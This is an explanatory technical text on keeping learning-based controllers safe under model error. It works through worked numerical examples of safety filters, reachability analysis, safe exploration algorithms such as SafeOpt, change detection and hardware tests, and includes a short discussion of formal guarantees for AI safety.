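The *robust* version requires this for every disturbance within the error bound. Suppose x = 0.8, â = 1.2 and the main controller proposes u = 0. The remaining distance is 0.2, so the next state may be at most 0.9. With u = 0, the model predicts 0.96. If the model were exact and there were no noise, the filter would change the input to −0.06. Allowing for noise of up to 0.1 lowers that to −0.16, and also allowing for an error of up to 0.08 in â lowers it to −0.22. A proposed input of −0.5 would pass unchanged.

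This check takes little computation because it covers only one step ahead. In continuous time, if the input enters the dynamics linearly and the model is exact, the check is a small quadratic program. It is hard to find a valid b, meaning one for which an allowed input satisfies the condition at every state in the set. If inputs are limited to 0.25 in magnitude, the b above is not valid. At x = 0.8 the filter can apply −0.22, but in the worst case the next state is 0.9, where the condition requires about −0.30. That exceeds the input limit, even though the state has not yet reached its own limit.

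Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*, work out where model error enters in continuous time. Only errors that change b matter. An error that moves the state parallel to the edge of the safe set does no harm, so the data need not determine the dynamics completely. For each recorded state xᵢ and input uᵢ, they bound how much the error at a new state x can differ from the recorded one by

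(L_f + L_g·‖uᵢ‖)·‖x − xᵢ‖,

where L_f and L_g limit how quickly the errors in the system's own motion and in the input's effect can change. The filter combines these bounds from all the recorded points. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated pendulum. The basic version requires known values of L_f and L_g, noise-free data and inputs without limits, though the paper notes that bounded noise would only add a constant to the bound.

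Uncertainty about the input's effect is a particular problem because a stronger input also makes the next state more uncertain. Suppose the running example has an unknown input gain b_u, so that x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b_u·u(t) + w(t). At x = 1, with a between 1.12 and 1.28, the input must lower the next state by at least 0.38. If b_u is between 0.5 and 1.5, u = −0.76 always does this. If b_u is between −0.1 and 2.1, no input works, because the designer doesn't know in which direction the input pushes the state.

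*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a suitable input to exist at a given state when the error bound comes from a Gaussian process. The paper presents these conditions as a first step towards identifying the minimum data a safety guarantee requires. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (Buch, Liao and Seiler, 2021) covers actuators whose real effect lies within a known range around the command. Its filter solves a second-order cone program, which is somewhat harder than a quadratic program but still convex.

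To guarantee safety, *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2020) requires every state, not just one, to have an input that satisfies the barrier condition for all errors within the bound. If the error bound for each of n state components holds with probability 1−ε, the guarantee over the whole state space holds with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With six components and ε = 0.01, that lower bound is about 94%.

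### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* looks more than one step ahead. For each proposed input, it searches for a backup plan that starts with this input, satisfies the tightened limits and ends in a terminal set. If there is such a plan, the input passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest input for which it can find such a plan.

For the car approaching a wall, the terminal set can be standing still. Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second and the error bound puts its maximum deceleration between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The backup plan must assume 4, so it needs 50 metres to stop, and the car covers another 2 metres before the next check. The filter therefore starts braking about 52 metres from the wall. If the model treated 8 as exact, the filter would start braking at about 27 metres, which is too late on a wet road. The error bound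 also makes the car brake earlier than necessary on a dry road.

This filter needs only a small terminal set computed in advance, rather than a large safe set, but it has to solve a planning problem at every step. The problem is again a quadratic program for linear systems and is usually non-convex for nonlinear ones. A variant called *model predictive shielding* needs less computation because it simulates a fixed backup controller instead of searching for a plan.

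Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, point out that a short planning horizon is often enough for safety, even if good performance requires a much longer one. A car can check whether it could still brake by looking a short way ahead, but it has to look further ahead to drive comfortably. Their filter also handles unbounded noise, and they demonstrate it on a simulated car that learns to follow a track.

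When a predictive filter can't certify a proposed input, it falls back on the last safe backup plan. That plan already allowed for every disturbance within the bound, so it remains safe even if the solver fails or runs out of time.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest possible safe set. It starts with the states that break a limit and works backwards, removing every state from which the worst disturbance could force a violation whatever the controller does.

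In the running example with inputs limited to 0.25 and a between 1.12 and 1.28 (an error bound of 0.08), the worst disturbance can break the safety limit in one step from a state above 0.90, in at most two steps from above 0.82, and in at most three from above 0.76. As the number of steps grows, this boundary settles at 0.54, and from any state up to that size the controller can keep the system safe forever. With an error bound of 0.04, the boundary is at 0.625, and with a known exactly it is at 0.75. In this example, better data enlarge the set of states from which safety is possible at all, as well as allowing bolder plans.

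In continuous time, finding the boundary requires solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, usually on a grid. With 100 grid points per state variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but the approximation has its own error. Once the equation is solved, checking an input takes little computation.

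A safe input always exists inside the computed set. Outside it, no controller can guarantee safety against every disturbance within the bound, and the filter can at best choose the input whose worst case is least bad. Schoellig and colleagues recommend reachability for systems with few states, barrier functions if the designer can construct a valid one, and predictive filters if the machine has enough computing power while it runs.

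### Predicting many steps with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process gives an error bound that varies with the state, so a controller can use smaller margins near the data. But its formulas predict only one step ahead from a known state. After that step the state is uncertain, and a normal distribution passed through a nonlinear function is no longer normal.

Most controllers therefore use approximations. *Linearisation* replaces the model with a straight line around the predicted mean. *Moment matching* computes the mean and variance of the next state and treats that state as normally distributed. *Sigma-point* methods send a few representative states through the model and estimate the spread from the results.

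Some methods also ignore correlations between the model errors at successive steps, which can make the margin much too small. Suppose a is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Without control or noise, a state of 0.1 grows to about 0.62 in ten steps. If a method treats the errors at each step as independent, it predicts a standard deviation of about 0.07 for that final state. But a is the same at every step, so the errors all have the same sign, and the correct standard deviation is about 0.2.

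Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, criticise such methods for leaving their own approximation errors out of the safety analysis. Their alternative encloses all possible next states in an ellipsoid, then encloses everything reachable from that ellipsoid in another, and so on. For an ellipsoid that extends at most r from its centre, they allow in each state component for an error of

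β·σ + L_g·r + (L_h/2)·r².

Here β·σ is the Gaussian process error bound at the centre, L_g limits how quickly the unknown part of the dynamics changes, and L_h limits how quickly the slope of the known part changes. If the bounds are right, the ellipsoids contain the true path.

The ellipsoids also contain many states that the system can't reach. For example, the smallest ellipse around a rectangle has 57% more area than the rectangle, and every step adds a similar excess. Koller and colleagues reduce the effect by planning two paths with the same first input. One uses the ellipsoids to show that the system can still return to a safe region. The other aims for good performance and uses an approximation that takes less computation. An error in the approximation may lead to a poor choice of input, but it doesn't affect the safety proof.

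Schoellig and colleagues show the cheaper approach in simulation with the car on hilly terrain. The car has to reach a goal without exceeding a speed of 0.6, using a Gaussian process model of the hills. Linearisation gives a predicted standard deviation σ_v for the speed at each future step, and the controller requires

|predicted speed| + β·σ_v ≤ 0.6.

For instance, if σ_v is 0.05 at some step, β = 2 lowers the planning limit at that step to 0.5. The controller also includes feedback that reduces deviations from the plan. Without it, the predicted uncertainty would grow faster and the margins would have to be larger.

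With β = 0, the car broke the speed limit. With β = 2, the observed violations disappeared, but the cost was higher because the car drove more cautiously. Adding data from the stretch of road that had no measurements lowered the cost, with β still at 2 and still no violations. The table for the running example shows the same effect, where a smaller model error raised the planning limit. However, β = 2 was a tuning choice and did not come from an error theorem, so the result is evidence that tightening works but does not guarantee that it always will.

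### What the proof assumes

All these methods prove that the state stays within its limits if certain assumptions hold. One is that the noise stays within its assumed limit. If the noise in the running example can reach 0.15 instead of 0.1, the deviation can reach 0.46, and a plan at 0.64 may lead to a state of 1.10. Another is that the model has the right form, because the computed bound doesn't cover errors such as those from fitting a straight line to a cubic rule.

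The designer also needs a known safe region to start from. Koller and colleagues assume a backup controller that already keeps the system safe from some initial region, and the predictive filters above need a terminal set. For a car, standing still may be enough, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple option. If the designer uses the learned model to find the safe region, errors in the model can make that region wrong too.

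The safety guarantee also requires the optimiser to return a plan that satisfies the constraints before the next input is due. The plan doesn't have to be optimal, because safety depends only on the constraints. Farokhi and colleagues' theorem assumes that a solution exists at each step, so its guarantee doesn't apply when there is none.

Sensor errors need their own margin. If the measured state in the running example can be wrong by 0.05, the feedback adds a deviation of up to 0.07 when â = 1.2. *Towards Safe World Models* argues more broadly that accurate predictions alone can't establish safety, since errors also enter through observations, planning and the execution of commands.

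Proposals to prove that AI systems are safe face the same condition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that a verifier prove that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of its surroundings. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also doubts that strong guarantees against major AI threats are possible in the near term. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann replies that the model can be vague as long as it covers what really happens, and that a monitor can switch to a backup controller if observations contradict it. A commenter finds it implausible that anyone could build such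 a model without making it too vague to be useful. The same difficulty arises when an error bound is so wide that no plan can be guaranteed safe, and nobody has yet shown how to avoid it in complex surroundings. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British programme directed by Ammann, has cancelled a planned second round of cyber-physical applications and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, mainly because AI advanced faster than expected. The programme's May 2026 thesis acknowledges that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check.

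### What the probability refers to

Koller and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1−δ, the system stay within its limits at *all* times. Farokhi and colleagues instead bound the chance of failure separately for each step. Wabersich and colleagues also state their limits for each step, with a probability that covers both the noise and the system's unknown parameters. A 95% guarantee of this kind could mean that every machine is safe 95% of the time, or that 95% of machines are always safe and the other 5% never are.

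The second possibility arises because an error bound computed from recorded data is either right or wrong for a given machine, and remains so on every run. In the earlier example of four trials from x = 0.5 with noise of either 0.1 or −0.1, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value for 14 out of 16 recordings on average, so an error bound of 0.1 holds with probability 87.5%. With this bound, the largest disturbance is 0.2, the margin is 0.4 and the planning limit is 0.6.

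One recording out of 16 gives the estimate of 1.0. If the plan then holds the state at 0.6, the true deviation follows

e(t+1) = 0.7·e(t) + 0.12 + w(t).

On average, e settles at 0.4, so the state varies around 1 and exceeds the limit about half the time. This happens on every long run, not on 12.5% of runs. If a manufacturer installs the controller in 1,000 identical machines, all of them will fail. One of the 16 recordings overestimates a by 0.2 instead, which also exceeds the error bound but is harmless here because it makes the feedback stronger. With the other 14 recordings, the state never exceeds the limit.

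The controller can sometimes detect an unlucky recording while it runs. With the estimate of 1.0, the model's prediction at x = 0.6 is wrong by 0.22 the first time the noise is 0.1. The bound allows at most 0.2, so this step proves that something is wrong while the state is still at 0.82. A monitor that compares each prediction with the result could then switch to a more cautious controller. But the monitor can easily miss an error only slightly larger than the bound, and it can't detect errors in states the machine has not yet visited.

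## How can a machine learn more while it runs without causing harm?

A running machine produces data that could shrink its error bound. But the most useful data come from states where the model is uncertain, and a controller that leaves a margin for error avoids those states. In the running example with noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the designer learns as much about a from one step starting at x = 0.5 as from 56 steps under the controller u = −0.7x, which keeps the state small.

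The size of the noise is easier to learn, because every step provides information about it, whatever the state. *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the dynamics are known and the noise is normally distributed with an unknown covariance. The controller subtracts each predicted state from the measured one, estimates the covariance from the differences, and adjusts its safety margin after every step. For a system with one state variable, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and an accepted failure chance of 5% per step, the margin is about 0.33 after 10 steps and 0.28 after 100, if the estimate is accurate. If the covariance were known exactly, the margin could be 0.20. The guarantee applies to one step at a time and holds only if some input satisfies the limits after they are tightened by the margin.

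Learning the dynamics requires going to less familiar states, so the controller has to decide which of them it can risk.

### SafeOpt

This decision is simplest when engineers tune a controller's settings on the machine, because they can try any setting without passing through others first. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt for such problems. It needs at least one setting known to be safe, a Gaussian process that gives a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the performance of each setting x, and a limit L on how fast performance can change between settings. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

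l(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

where h is the lowest acceptable performance.

SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of safe setting. Some might be the best, because their upper bound u(x) is at least as high as every lower bound. Others are *expanders*, which could make a new setting count as safe if their performance were as high as u(x). Of these candidates, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

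As an example, a machine has a dial with settings 0 to 10. Its performance must stay above 0, and each notch changes it by at most 1. Only setting 3 is known to be safe. To keep the arithmetic simple, each test is accurate to within 0.2, and all other bounds come from the slope limit instead of a Gaussian process.

| Test | Setting | Result | Lower bound | Settings now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
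| 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2 to 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2 to 9 |

After the first test, the performance at setting 4 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.1. If it were 3.1, every setting up to 7 would be safe, so setting 4 is an expander. Setting 2 is equally uncertain, and the choice between them is arbitrary. After the second test, setting 6 has the widest range, from 0.5 to 4.9. If the true performance is 0.3 at setting 9 and −0.7 at setting 10, the algorithm never tries setting 10, because trying it would require a performance of at least 1 at setting 9.

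Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm tests only safe settings and eventually finds one within a chosen distance of the best it can safely reach. It can't cross a gap of unsafe settings, so if the dial went up to 15 and the best setting, 13, lay beyond such a gap, the algorithm would never find it.

They also tested SafeOpt on data from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cords of injured rats, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. A standard optimiser without safety limits soon chose bad configurations, while SafeOpt very rarely did. On artificial functions, they compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the safe setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

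A bound that is too loose can stop exploration completely. If the designer of the dial assumed a slope limit of 2.5, even knowing exactly that setting 3 performs at 2.0 would not show that its neighbours are safe. SafeOpt's original confidence formula is an extreme case. With δ = 0.05, if the tests could have provided one unit of information (in natural logarithms), the formula extends the band at least 211 standard deviations on each side of the prediction on the tenth test. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably, and in Fiedler and colleagues' tests such bounds often kept it from starting.

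Later versions made the method more practical. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses only the confidence band and needs no Lipschitz constant, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety limits at once.

### From settings to states

A machine can't always return to its previous state. For example, a rover that drives into a crater to take a measurement may be unable to climb out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires that the machine be able to both reach a new state and return from it safely. The method assumes the dynamics are known and learns only which states are safe.

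If the dynamics are unknown, the way back is uncertain too. In the running example with inputs limited to 0.25 and a between 1.12 and 1.28, the controller can guarantee safety only from states up to 0.54. It can't hold the state at that limit, because noise or model error could push the state past it. If the controller keeps the state as close to the limit as it safely can, the state averages about 0.40.

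A hundred steps there reduce the error bound from 0.08 to about 0.042, if the estimate stays at 1.2 and the bound is two standard errors. The edge of the safe set then moves out to 0.62, and the average state can rise to 0.50. Another hundred steps reduce the bound to 0.029 and move the edge to 0.66. Under u = −0.7x, the first hundred steps would have reduced the bound only from 0.08 to 0.077.

Koller and colleagues apply this principle to nonlinear systems. Their two-path controller always keeps a plan for returning to a known safe region.

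In simulations of a pendulum, a four-step return plan gave the most information. A one-step plan let the system go only one step outside the safe region, and it soon learned little more. With a five-step plan, the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the controller became too cautious.

They also simulated a cart that balances a pole while driving towards the end of a rail. A controller that observed the limits approximately but had no return plan failed in 42 of 48 runs when it planned 5 steps ahead, in 5 when it planned 10 ahead, and in 9 when it planned 15 ahead. The safe controller, which kept a two-step return plan, never failed. When it planned 15 steps ahead, its total cost was only slightly higher, at 163 compared with 153 for the other controller's successful runs. When it planned 5 or 10 steps ahead, it was much slower to reach its goal.

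However, these tests replaced the proven error bound with two standard deviations, and the designers derived the backup controller from the true system. An engineer with an unknown machine would need another way to find a safe backup controller.

### Exploring with a guarantee

A return plan keeps the machine safe, but it doesn't ensure that the machine learns anything. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees of both safety and learning for a machine that can't be reset and has to learn from one continuous run.

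Their algorithm keeps the set of all dynamics that lie within every Gaussian process error band computed so far. It looks for a control policy that meets two conditions:

- For every model in the set and all permitted noise, the machine stays within its limits and ends in a known safe region. This is the pessimistic condition.
- For at least one model in the set, the machine passes through a state and input where the error band is wider than a threshold. This is the optimistic condition.

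The machine carries out the policy, adds the measurements to its data and repeats the search. It stops when no policy meets both conditions.

The optimistic model is probably wrong, so the machine may never reach its destination. The main idea of the proof is that the machine learns something either way. Suppose a drone plans to fly through a gap where the wind is uncertain. If it reaches the gap, it measures the wind there. If it drifts off course, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the route, and the drift provides data about that error.

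For this argument to work, the planned destination must be more uncertain than the level ε_c at which a measurement counts as informative. The required width is

ε_d = ε_c + L_w·S·(ε_c + η), where S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1).

Here η is the largest possible noise, H is the number of planned steps, L limits how fast nearby states can move apart in the controlled system, and L_w limits how fast the width of the error band changes between states.

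Even if ε_c is almost zero, noise keeps ε_d well above it. With η = 0.1, H = 10, L = 1 and L_w = 0.2, the algorithm stops once it can find no error band wider than about 0.52. A model with error bands that wide would be very inaccurate for a state with a limit of 1. If feedback reduces L to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.065. The guarantee of learning the dynamics to any chosen tolerance therefore holds only for tolerances above a level set by the noise, and that level can be high if the controlled system amplifies small differences.

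With probability at least 1−δ, the machine is safe at all times and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then, the algorithm can verify nearly every policy that is safe on the true system with a small margin, if a continuous path of safe policies connects it to one already known to be safe. The number of rounds grows roughly with 1/ε_c², so halving ε_c requires about four times as many rounds.

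Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the data that any algorithm needs for near-optimal control. For the squared exponential kernel, it matches their own requirement up to powers of a logarithm, but with six states and a tolerance of 0.01, those powers alone differ by a factor of nearly a million. The proof also needs the function norm B, which engineers don't know how to determine, and a safe region in which the controller can steer every model in the set from any state to any other.

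A machine with a particular job to do would waste time learning everything. A second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the best reward that any model in the set allows with the reward it can guarantee for all of them. It explores only until these two rewards are close, and it replans after each informative measurement without first returning to the safe region.

In simulations of a drone with six states and a car with four, SageDynX tracked a path with about a tenth of the accumulated error of a method that didn't learn and one that explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps before starting the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds. SageDynX probably has the strongest theoretical result so far on safe learning of dynamics, but the evidence for its performance comes only from simulation.

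### Learning when the system itself is random

Prajapat and colleagues assume a strict limit on the noise. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) drop this assumption and learn the probability distribution of the state at each moment under each control. Their theory assumes at least one control known to be safe, at least one known to return the system to where it can be reset, and a distribution that changes smoothly with the control, the time and the state.

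The method runs each chosen control many times and estimates how often the system is safe and how often it can be reset. It then tests the most uncertain control among those whose lower bounds on both probabilities exceed chosen thresholds. The theorem guarantees that every tested control meets the thresholds and that the final model's error is bounded.

The amount of data required grows quickly as the target uncertainty shrinks. In the paper's example of a very smooth system, halving the target uncertainty takes up to 8 times as many controls, each run up to 512 times as often, for a total of up to about 4,000 times as many runs.

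The safety threshold also applies to each moment separately, so with a threshold of 90%, more than a tenth of runs may leave the safe region at some point. This might be acceptable for an investment portfolio, one of the paper's examples, but not for a passenger aircraft.

The researchers simulated an object moving in a plane with strong random disturbances near one point. Stricter thresholds limited exploration to fewer controls and made the final model much less accurate over the whole range. With a 90% threshold, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probability was 0.70, compared with 0.002 without a threshold. A model that always predicted 50% would have an error of at most 0.25. The model probably underestimated safety, because this kind of regression falls back towards zero for untested controls and so treats them as unsafe. The method had therefore certified only a small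 part of what was actually safe.

### Dual control

All these algorithms treat exploration as a separate goal or condition. *Dual control*, which the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960, values exploration by how much it improves control. Every input both changes the state and produces information, and better information makes later inputs more effective. A dual controller minimises the total expected cost, taking into account how each input affects the information available later.

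If b in the running example x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t) is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the expected square of the next state is (1.2x)² + u² plus the noise variance. Any nonzero input raises this value, because it is equally likely to push the state in either direction. A controller that minimises only this value therefore always chooses u = 0 and never learns b. With uniformly distributed noise, the average squared state grows from zero to about 0.28 in ten steps.

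A dual controller would give the system a small push. At x = 0, an input of 0.11 leads to a next state between 0.01 and 0.21 if b is 1, and between −0.21 and −0.01 if b is −1, so the controller can determine b with certainty from the sign of the next state. The push adds 0.012 to the expected squared state once, and from then on the controller can keep the average squared state at about 0.003. The push is also safe because the state stays far from its limit for either value of b.

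In this example the controller only has to keep track of one extra number, the probability that b is 1. In general it has to plan over everything it might learn, and an exact solution is out of reach for almost any realistic machine. Engineers therefore approximate it, for example by minimising

expected cost − λ·(expected reduction in uncertainty),

where λ is a tuning choice. Prajapat and colleagues describe active learning in predictive control as based largely on heuristics, without strong guarantees of exploration. Such a bonus also doesn't make exploration safe, so the controller still needs a return plan or a safety filter.

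### Noticing that the bound has become false

The methods so far mostly assume that the dynamics stay the same. SafeOpt and Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm keep the tightest bounds they have ever computed, so old data never lose weight. If a car's brakes wear, such an algorithm will still rely on measurements from when they were new and certify braking distances that are now too short.

If the designer knows how fast the machine can change, they can allow for it in the bound. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds an allowance for time to SafeOpt's safety rule. In the dial example, suppose performance can fall by up to 0.1 an hour. After eight hours, the lower bound at setting 3 drops from 1.7 to 0.9, which is too low to certify its neighbours without a new test. A sudden change, such as a new load or a wet road, needs a different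 approach.

The most direct check compares each prediction with what happens next. In the earlier tube design with â = 1.2, the state stays within its limit of 1 as long as the disturbance, which includes model error, never exceeds 0.18. If a heavier load raises a to 1.3, the disturbance becomes 0.1x + w, which can exceed 0.18 only when x is above 0.8. Until the disturbance exceeds 0.18, the original safety proof still holds, even though a is outside its assumed bound. The controller can detect the first violation when it measures the next state. A disturbance of 0.19 could take the state at most 0.01 past the limit.

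This is a strong guarantee for the time before detection, but it requires accurate state measurements and bounded noise. It also doesn't limit the damage from a large, sudden change, because the first violation may be large. If the noise is unbounded, one large prediction error may be due to chance, so the controller has to judge how likely it is that the system has changed.

### Bayesian validation

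*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) uses a Gaussian process to assess evidence about model error. The framework first computes a safe set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, using the Gaussian process's error band as the disturbance bound. Repeating this computation can take minutes, so between updates the controller only checks whether the old bound is still credible.

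Suppose the bound on the model error at some state is ±0.08, which is two standard deviations, so confidence in the bound is about 95%. A new measurement there, with a standard deviation of 0.05, shows an error of 0.2. Combining this measurement with the earlier estimate gives an estimated error of 0.078 with a standard deviation of 0.031, and confidence in the old bound drops to about 53%. A second measurement of 0.2 reduces it to 11%. When the confidence falls below a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over from the learning one.

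Reachability assigns every state a safety value, and the states with equal values form nested rings inside the safe set. If the bound is right all along one ring between the current state and the outside, the safe controller can stop the state from crossing that ring, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. The framework therefore computes the probability that the bound is right along at least one such ring. If the safe controller takes over when this probability falls to 90%, the machine has at least a 90% chance of staying safe forever.

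That figure depends on the Gaussian process describing the machine well. The calculation also has to represent each ring by about 25 points, because standard numerical methods can't handle many more. A check that uses only the model near the current state takes less computation, but its guarantee holds only near that state. Since the kernel settings stay fixed between updates, a surprising measurement shifts the estimate without widening the error band. The band may therefore be too narrow after a sudden change.

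### Event-triggered learning

Other monitors use averages over many steps. In *Event-triggered Learning*, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019) consider machines that share data over a network. Each receiver predicts the sender's state with a model, and the sender transmits a measurement only when the prediction error grows too large. If transmissions become more or less frequent than the model implies, the model no longer fits and the system learns a new one.

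Hoeffding's inequality sets the threshold for an alarm that triggers learning. Suppose the model implies an average of 20 steps between transmissions, the longest possible gap is 50 steps, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. The average of the last 50 gaps must then differ from 20 by at least 9.6 to trigger learning. If the true average has fallen to 10, collecting 50 new gaps takes about 500 steps. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many gaps. *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (2018) points out that the trigger may fire by chance even when the model is perfect.

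*Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) presents a method that monitors the control cost and starts a learning experiment when the cost leaves the range the model predicts. Otherwise, the controller stays the same, which avoids unnecessary experiments. The triggers limit false alarms, but they don't guarantee that the machine is safe before a real alarm. A machine that usually stays near its target could have a normal average cost even if its model had become badly wrong near the safety limit.

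Relearning too early can also cause trouble, because data recorded while the system is still changing would describe neither its old behaviour nor its new one. *Hierarchical Event-triggered Learning for Cyclically Excited Systems* (2019) recommends waiting until the change is complete.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès proposed a remedy in 2021, *adaptive conformal inference*, which widens the error bound after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. If δ is the target miss rate, the method sets the bound at each step for a working rate δₜ and then updates it:

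δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ·(δ − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so the two balance at one miss in 20.

The method reacts after a single miss, and its guarantee holds without assumptions about the data or the model. Over T steps, the miss rate differs from the target by at most (max(δ₁, 1−δ₁) + γ)/(γT). If δ₁ = 0.05, the miss rate is at most about 15% over 1,000 steps and 6% over 10,000.

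The guarantee does not restrict when the misses occur. They may all come in a row just after the road turns wet, when a correct bound matters most. After six misses in a row in this example, δₜ falls below zero and the bound becomes infinite. No plan can then satisfy the tightened limits, so the machine needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the bound.

### After the alarm

A fallback designed for the old dynamics may fail on the new ones. Suppose the inputs in the running example are limited to 0.25, and an alarm tells the controller that a may now be as high as 1.4. The controller can now guarantee safety only from states up to 0.375. A state of 0.6 was safe under a well-learned model of the old system, but if the system was in that state when the alarm came, no controller can rule out a violation. The designer could prevent this by keeping the state below 0.375 from the start, but would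 have to decide in advance how large a change to prepare for, and the machine would lose much of the range that learning had made available.

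## What have tests on physical machines shown?

In recent hardware tests, controllers with explicit error bounds have stayed within their safety limits. But the tests are short, and the program that runs on the machine often differs from the one the proof covers. Drones trained by reinforcement learning had no such error bounds and still beat human champions in races.

### A pendulum and a small drone

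Tokmak and colleagues tested their sampling-based error bound on a Furuta pendulum, which is hinged to the end of a horizontal arm that a motor swings to keep the pendulum balanced upright. The motor command is a weighted sum of the two angles and their speeds. The algorithm tuned the weights on the angles, choosing from 10,201 combinations, and the researchers gave it one combination they knew to be safe. Each test lasted 1,000 control steps and counted as safe if the arm stayed within 90 degrees of its central position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright.

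All 20 tests were safe, and the pendulum swung much less with the final weights than with the initial ones. The bound assumed a noise limit of 0.05 and a particular distribution of random functions. The researchers did not run another method on the pendulum, so the test doesn't show whether a simpler algorithm would also have stayed safe.

*Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a predictive controller that uses Gaussian processes on a Crazyflie, a small drone with four rotors. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position, and a laptop computed the commands 50 times a second. The drone had to follow a path without crossing a boundary. It never crossed, and the controller always found a valid plan.

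However, the Gaussian processes were trained on data from a simulated drone, and the paper leaves training on real flight data to future work. Their standard deviations therefore describe uncertainty about the simulated drone, and the successful flight is little evidence that they bound the error on the real one. The real drone also showed some steady tracking error, possibly from effects missing from the simulator.

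Researchers have also tested similar methods on larger machines. In 2019, Kabzan and colleagues combined a Gaussian process with predictive control on a race car, and in 2022, Neural-Fly helped drones fly accurately in strong wind. Both experiments showed that learning from a machine's own data can improve its performance, but neither was designed to measure how often an error bound fails.

### How much a clean test proves

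If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs can't exclude at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 20 pendulum tests produced no failures, which shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Tokmak and colleagues' theorem allows a failure rate of up to 10% per test, and confirming that limit would have taken 29 tests without a failure. If the true failure rate were 10%, 20 tests would still produce no failures about one time in eight.

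A hundred runs without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of 3%. At that rate, a machine that runs 1,000 times a year would fail about 30 times. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Repeated runs with a controller designed from one recording also test only that recording's error bound. To test by counting failures whether the bound holds for 95% of possible recordings, engineers would need 59 trials in a row without a failure, each with a new recording and a new controller. This is practical in simulation but very expensive on hardware.

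Worst-case guarantees are even harder to test, because the worst case may almost never occur. In the running example with evenly spread noise, the chance that five noise values in a row all exceed 0.08 is one in 100,000. A controller whose margin is slightly too small could therefore pass thousands of test runs. Comparing every prediction with the measured result can reveal more than counting violations does.

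### Cooling plants

Data-driven controllers have run for much longer in cooling plants, where engineers have combined uncertainty estimates with several other safeguards. In 2018 DeepMind and Google let a learned controller directly operate the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Until then, a similar system had only recommended actions, which operators found too much work to carry out by hand.

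*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned controller for data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the learned controller breaks a limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also return to the old control rules at any time.

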